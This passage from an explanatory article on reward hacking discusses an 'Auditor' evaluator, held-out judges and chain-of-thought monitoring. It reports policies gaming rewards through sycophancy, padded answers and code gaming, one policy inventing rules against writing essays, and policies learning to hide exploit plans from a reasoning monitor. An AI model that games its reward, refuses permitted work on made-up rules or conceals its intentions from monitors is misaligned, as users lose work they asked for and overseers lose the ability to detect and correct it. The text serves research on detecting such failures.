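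Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor outperforms the retrained reward model because retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor is also frozen during policy training, so the same objection applies to it. They argue that it can withstand an ordinary policy because it has already faced a Hacker that tried to evade it. That is plausible for the exploits the Hacker found, but the runs don't show how well the Auditor would work under much longer training.

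An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced other exploits unevenly. It cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178 but lowered code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. The researchers acknowledge that the Auditor may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. If annotators preferred confident answers, confidence would appear among the genuine examples. To reduce that risk, they checked the preferred answers against a measure of success for each task, which is again ground truth from outside the game.

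### Evaluators that never enter training

Any evaluator that supplies a reward, including an Auditor, becomes a target for optimization. Developers can avoid this by keeping some judges, labels or tests out of the reward and using them only to check whether a training run has gone wrong.

Keeping an evaluator out of the reward protects only against errors that the policy has to learn from that evaluator. GPT-4.1 played no part in training the policy that invented rules against writing essays, but it also rated that policy's answers highly because it shared the gold judge's weakness. A held-out evaluator therefore also needs to be independent in Kohli's sense.

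A team also puts some optimisation pressure on a held-out evaluator when it uses the evaluator's scores to choose between policies, and more if it changes the reward after each bad result. One remedy is to reserve a final set of labels for a single use just before release.

Developers can treat the policy's reasoning in the same way. Many language models write a chain of thought before the final answer, and this working text sometimes contains an open plan to exploit the reward. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is not to show graders the chain of thought. The reward then puts no direct pressure on the policy to make its reasoning look innocent, and a separate monitor can still read that reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and co-workers at OpenAI warned that training against such a monitor can teach a policy to hide its intentions while still exploiting the reward.

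If the reasoning is hidden from the grader, the grader will reward a successful exploit even when the reasoning openly describes it. The monitor can report the exploit, but the developers then have to repair the task or the grader without penalising the reasoning that revealed it. If they discard every run the monitor flags, they select for policies whose reasoning reveals no exploits. The separation is also incomplete, since the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and training on one can change the other.
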